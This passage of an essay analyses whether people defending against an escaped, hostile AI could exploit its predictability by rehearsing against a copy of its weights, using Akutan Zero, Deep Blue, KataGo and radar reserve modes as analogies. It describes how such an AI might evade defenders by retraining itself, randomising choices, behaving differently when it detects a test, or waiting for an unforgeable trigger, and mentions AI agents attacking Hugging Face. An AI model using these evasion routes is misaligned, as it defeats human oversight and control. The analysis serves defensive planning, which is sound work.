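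One of his examples is the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific. As eight of them crossed the International Date Line, all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testers had missed the problem. An enemy with a single F-22 could have found it by flying across the same line, and would then have known that all eight had it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements. Human operators regained control and stopped the batteries, and Scharre thinks a fully autonomous version could have shot down far more friendly aircraft. A hostile AI would have to supervise its copies with other copies, which might share the misjudgment they were supposed to catch.

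These were accidents, so they are weak evidence of what an enemy could achieve on purpose. Scharre was also writing about systems that follow programmed rules and can't question a strange order. Language models sometimes can, and one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Crude tricks may therefore fail against copies that still share subtler mistakes.

### A captured fighter and secret radar settings

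In June 1942 a Japanese Zero fighter crash-landed on Akutan Island, Alaska. A US Navy crew inspected it on July 12, and the Navy shipped it to San Diego and repaired it. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies*, test flights showed that the Zero was less maneuverable at high speed and had trouble rolling right. The Navy then told its pilots to escape from a dogfight by diving fast and rolling right. CAF Utah Wing's *Koga's Zero* adds that the test pilot, Eddie Sanders, made 24 flights between September 20 and October 15, and that there is no evidence Japan knew the Navy had salvaged the plane.

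This is close to what defenders would hope to do with a copy of an AI. Japanese pilots differed from one another, but every Zero of that model had the same wings, so testing one aircraft was enough to learn the limits of them all. Japan also couldn't redesign the wings in a few weeks. But knowing that the Zero handled badly in a fast dive helped American pilots only because their own planes handled better in one.

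Historians disagree about how much the captured plane mattered. A forum post by Jenisch, in *Influence of the Akutan Zero in Allied tactics*, quotes a summary of the dispute that cites the Thach Weave, a tactic in which two fighters repeatedly turn toward each other so that each can shoot at an enemy behind the other. John Thach devised it before the attack on Pearl Harbor, using intelligence reports on how the Zero had performed in China. Naval Officers Club's *Debunking the myth* also lists as disputed whether this was the first flyable Zero captured, and whether mock battles against it produced the tactics that beat the Zero. Black-box observation had therefore produced at least one successful tactic before the capture, and the captured plane may mostly have confirmed and refined what pilots were learning.

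Armed forces also hide some behavior so that enemies can't study it. Wartime reserve modes are settings of radars, radios and other equipment that crews avoid using in peacetime. A radar might keep certain frequencies or pulse patterns for war, for example, so that nobody can record them and build a jammer in advance. But crews then get less realistic practice, and the enemy can start recording as soon as they switch the mode on.

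A radar's reserve mode works best against an enemy who listens from a distance, because one who captures the radar may find the unused settings inside it. Similarly, an AI might never show customers how it would behave in a conflict, but the developer would have the weights that produce that behavior. The defenders would still have to find a situation that triggers it, and they might never do so if the AI waited for a signal they couldn't forge.

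### The case that it would not help

However, predictability might matter less if the AI were very capable, because it might make few mistakes that people could exploit, and foreseeing a good move doesn't make it worse.

The AI would also have copies of itself. It could train opponents against them to find flaws, as researchers did against KataGo, and repair or avoid those flaws before it began a conflict. It could choose when to begin, perhaps after changing itself enough to make the developer's copy a poor guide to its behavior. Where it needed surprise, it could base its choices on random numbers or on a secret that its copies share but that isn't in the weights. It might also act so fast that people had no time to use what they knew about it.

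Self-testing may be less effective than this suggests, because an AI can overlook its own flaw even when it plays against itself, as KataGo did with rings of stones. Most of the other steps in the argument depend on how well the AI prepares. An exception is the claim that foreseeing a strong opponent's moves can be worthless, and chess provides some evidence for it.

### What chess players gained from studying programs

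Strong chess players prepare for an opponent by replaying that opponent's games. Once the best programs were approaching grandmaster strength, players began to study the programs' games closely too. As Müller and Schaeffer recount in *Man Versus Machine* (2018), programs calculated short sequences very well but often misjudged closed positions, in which pawns block the board and an advantage takes many moves to build.

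David Bronstein, who had once played for the world championship, lost to the program Hitech in 1990 at the Aegon tournament, an annual Dutch event that matched people against programs. In 1992 and 1993, when he was in his late sixties, he scored 11½ points out of 12 there. One of his tricks was to let a program win a pawn and then attack its king, which worked against programs from different developers. But in 1993 the programs as a group outscored the people for the first time, by 98½ to 93½, and they won easily in 1995 and 1996. Studying the programs made Bronstein much more successful than most human players, but it didn't stop the programs from overtaking people in general.

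Garry Kasparov's two matches against IBM's Deep Blue show how much can depend on recent information. In February 1996 he lost the first of six games. He then studied the program's play, found weaknesses, and won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. He lost the May 1997 rematch 3½ to 2½.

Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, explain that IBM had prepared in secret. Outsiders knew only that the machine had a new chip and that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was working on it full-time. But the Deep Blue team could look up Kasparov's games, since shops sold hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games on CD. According to Sadler (2024), in *Deep Blue rediscovered*, the team had increased the number of features the machine used to evaluate positions from 6,400 to 8,000. Kasparov decided to use the early games to learn the machine's tendencies, which meant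 playing more passively than he liked. An opponent with a copy of the machine could have learned them in practice games before the match.

Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes Kasparov's explanation of a move he played in the last game. He invited Deep Blue, playing White, to sacrifice a piece for a pawn because he thought a machine wouldn't do so without a concrete gain in sight. Deep Blue made the sacrifice immediately, and he concluded that its team had already added the move to its library of prepared openings. Schaeffer and Plaat, who wrote soon after the match, thought he had simply played two moves in the wrong order.

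If Kasparov's account is right, his general understanding of chess programs misled him because of one entry in a list he hadn't seen. Practice against a current copy would have revealed that entry, but practice against an older machine or a commercial program wouldn't have. He later asked for the logs of ten Deep Blue games before any further match, and IBM never played him again.

Vladimir Kramnik had better conditions against Deep Fritz in 2002 than Kasparov had against Deep Blue. Fritz's developers froze the code before the match, and Kramnik had several months to practice against a copy. The match ended 4–4. Kramnik had analyzed the Deep Blue games with Fritz on a laptop and found that Fritz usually chose slightly better moves in positions that depended on judgment. He did better than Kasparov against what was probably a stronger program, and practicing against the copy may be part of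 the reason. One match by each player can't prove this, though, and the copy couldn't prevent Kramnik's own errors. He blundered a piece in the fifth game and lost the sixth after an unnecessary sacrifice.

Kramnik lost his second match against Deep Fritz in 2006. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he writes that by about 2010 people had no chance against the best programs.

Anyone can download Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and look up its reply to any move, which makes it much easier to search for a winning plan. If each side has about 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next five moves by each side. An opponent who can compute Stockfish's replies has to consider only their own choices, which leaves about 24 million. At one second per reply, a thousand computers could try them all in about seven hours. But the search helps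 only if at least one of these lines leads to an advantage. Go players found a large mistake that they could steer the Go program KataGo into, but nobody seems to have found a comparably reliable trick against today's best chess programs.

An opponent who has a copy can also use its abilities. A chess player who repeats Stockfish's suggestions plays as well as Stockfish. Scharre went further in 2016 and called teams of humans and machines the best chess players in the world, although he added in a note that people would eventually contribute nothing as programs improved. Sadler doubts Kasparov's similar claim that a person with a machine is stronger than the machine alone. In a conflict with an AI, relying on a copy for advice would also be risky, because the copy would have the same weights as the enemy and perhaps the same aims.

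### Whether the defenders' copy is still current

An AI that had escaped its developer's control could retrain itself, and the developer's copy would then show how the AI used to behave. Similarly, what Kasparov knew about Deep Blue from their 1996 match was badly out of date when they played again 15 months later.

Studying an old copy can still save the defenders work. KataGo's attackers, for example, beat patched versions by retraining their old adversary instead of starting again. Suppose the defenders know many exploits, and each update by the AI leaves 80 percent of the remaining ones working. About half would work after three updates, a third after five and a tenth after ten. If the defenders could test which ones still worked, even the last few might be enough.

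The AI would have reasons to stay the same. Retraining uses computers that it may need for the conflict, and it could introduce new flaws or alter the AI's aims. If each copy retrained separately, the copies might stop trusting one another. If they all switched to one new version, the defenders could get a current copy again by capturing just one machine.

The AI could also change its copies' behavior without retraining them, by giving them new instructions or letting them build up notes that the defenders have never seen. As with Deep Blue's opening library, a small addition could invalidate an otherwise sound prediction. Defenders would therefore benefit from capturing the copies' notes as well as their weights.

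A copy may also exist but be unavailable to the people who need it, as METR found when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Defenders outside the developer might lose days to legal and security arrangements before they could start rehearsing with it.

### Whether they have time to rehearse

The U.S. Navy took ten weeks to go from inspecting the Akutan Zero, a captured Japanese fighter, to flying it, which was fast enough in a war that lasted years. A thousand chips could have trained the ring attack on KataGo, a Go program, in a little over two days if the work had divided perfectly among them.

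Some conflicts between machines could be over before then. Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of nearly 10 percent in the Dow Jones Industrial Average within minutes. Prosecutors later accused a trader in London of manipulating the market with his own algorithms, so behavioral hacking may have played a part. Scharre warned of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018), pointing out that stock exchanges can stop trading when prices fall too quickly but battlefields have no such mechanism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he also discussed a future in which machines make the decisions in large-scale war.

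In a conflict that lasted an hour, the defenders could use only what they had already prepared. They would have to study the AI while it still seemed safe, as Thach studied the Zero before the United States was at war with Japan.

Developers already do some of this when they look for flaws before a release, but they try to repair what they find. Each successful repair makes the model safer to use but also removes an exploit that defenders might later need. Keeping a flaw in reserve would be dangerous because criminals or the AI itself could find it. A developer that repairs everything it can would begin a conflict knowing mainly about flaws it had failed to fix.

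### Whether they can stage the decisive situation

The Akutan Zero handled the same way over San Diego as it would have in battle. A chess program given the same position and settings will also usually play the same way in practice as in a match. A language model, however, may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, so rehearsing an attack on a copy could give a false result even if the copy's weights are identical to the target's.

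Some reactions should be easier to rehearse because they don't depend on what the AI thinks is at stake. The defenders could measure how long a copy waits for another copy that has stopped responding before replacing it, or which damaged files make it restart a task. If copies always waited ten minutes, the defenders would know that after disconnecting one server they had ten minutes to reach the next. They could observe this ordinary behavior thousands of times, and the AI might not think to hide it.

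Who chooses the situation also matters. If the defenders have rehearsed 20 of 200 equally likely situations, they have a 10 percent chance of being ready for the one that arises. An AI that knows which 20 they have rehearsed could avoid them all. But if the defenders can create one of the 20 themselves, as KataGo's opponents could create a ring, the other 180 matter much less.

The defenders also have to think of the right situation to test. Testers could easily have simulated an F-22 crossing the Date Line, but the problem appeared only when real aircraft crossed it.

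### How well the AI could study people

People leave records, as Kasparov did. Armies publish doctrine, and politicians explain their reasoning in speeches and memoirs. An AI that had broken into government networks might also have their private messages. It would need to predict only the few dozen people who would decide how to respond, and they tend to have long public records.

Still, the AI couldn't restart those people and test them again. It would have to build imitations, and Ballestero and colleagues' test of personas suggests that language models imitate human variety poorly.

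Doctrine can also be a bad guide to what a person will do. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Soviet rules required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack. He thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. Scharre uses the story to show the value of human judgment, but it also shows that an enemy who had read the rules would have predicted the wrong action.

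Defenders would lose much of this advantage if they let AI systems make their decisions. The hostile AI could download any open-weight model they relied on and rehearse against it. If the defenders used copies of the hostile AI's own model, it would already have the model to rehearse against. Keeping people in charge of some decisions, and keeping some plans off any computer the AI could reach, would serve the same purpose as a wartime reserve mode.

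The advantage from prediction depends on how much better one side predicts the other than it is predicted itself. Suppose a conflict consists of many rounds of matching pennies. In half the rounds, only the defenders can try to predict the AI's move, and they are right 90 percent of the time. In the other half, only the AI can try to predict the defenders' move, and it is right 60 percent of the time. The defenders gain an average of 0.3 of the stake per round. If the AI were also right 90 percent of the time, the defenders would gain nothing on average.

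### Predictability against numbers, speed and coordination

An attacker with many copies normally gets many chances. Suppose the defenders have a reply that stops a copy 99 percent of the time. If it fails at random, each additional copy has its own chance of getting through. But if it fails only when the defenders have misjudged the policy the copies share, it stops either every copy or none.

| Copies that attack | Chance that at least one gets through, if failures are independent | Chance if the reply stops all or none |
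|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 1% |

If all the copies share one flaw and the reply exploits it reliably, sending more copies gives the AI no extra chances. But if the reply fails, all 1,000 get through. The AI can also move toward the middle column by varying its copies in ways that affect whether the reply works. One success is then enough if a single copy can do the decisive damage or start running new copies elsewhere.

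Having many copies to deal with also makes it harder for defenders to act on what they know. If 50 teams each need an hour to shut down one copy, they need 20 hours for 1,000 copies, and the copies they haven't reached will see what is happening. If defenders can instead respond with a message that software sends to every copy at once, the AI's numbers and speed help it much less. The most valuable exploits would therefore be those that machines can carry out without further human decisions, although automatic responses could themselves become targets for behavioral hacking.

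Identical copies can divide up work easily because they have the same skills and much the same aims, but this similarity also makes them predictable. An AI that replaced them with ten differently trained models would be harder to defeat with one exploit, but the ten might disagree or misunderstand one another. Giving identical copies a shared secret would be easier than training different models, but it wouldn't prevent a mistake that every copy makes.

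### When it would be decisive, useful or negligible

The table sets out what the defenders would need for predictability to have each degree of importance.

| | Decisive | Useful | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their copy | Same weights as the enemy, and similar instructions and notes | An earlier version | No copy they can run |
| Their time | Enough to find a reply and prepare to use it everywhere | Enough to learn some common habits | None, with nothing prepared |
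| The situation | One they have rehearsed and can bring about | One that resembles their rehearsals | One they can't stage or foresee |
| The flaw | One reply disables nearly every copy | A reply works on some copies or gains time | No better reply exists |
| The AI's view of them | It can't anticipate the reply | It foresees some of their plans | It foresees the reply and prepares for it |

Predictability would be decisive only if all or nearly all of the conditions in the first column held. The "useful" column requires much less, and a modest gain could still matter. If knowing the copies' habits let the defenders disconnect a data center before the AI could move its weights, they might not need to win any other part of the conflict. A single entry in the last column could make the advantage negligible. A human chess player, for example, can have a perfect copy of the opponent, unlimited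 time and any position to practice from, and still lose because there is no better reply to find.

These conditions would change during a conflict. Just after an AI broke free, the developer's copy would still match it, the AI would have had little time to test itself for flaws, and it might have few copies outside the developer's servers. Later it could retrain itself, spread and study its opponents. Rehearsals the defenders had completed beforehand would therefore help most in the first hours.
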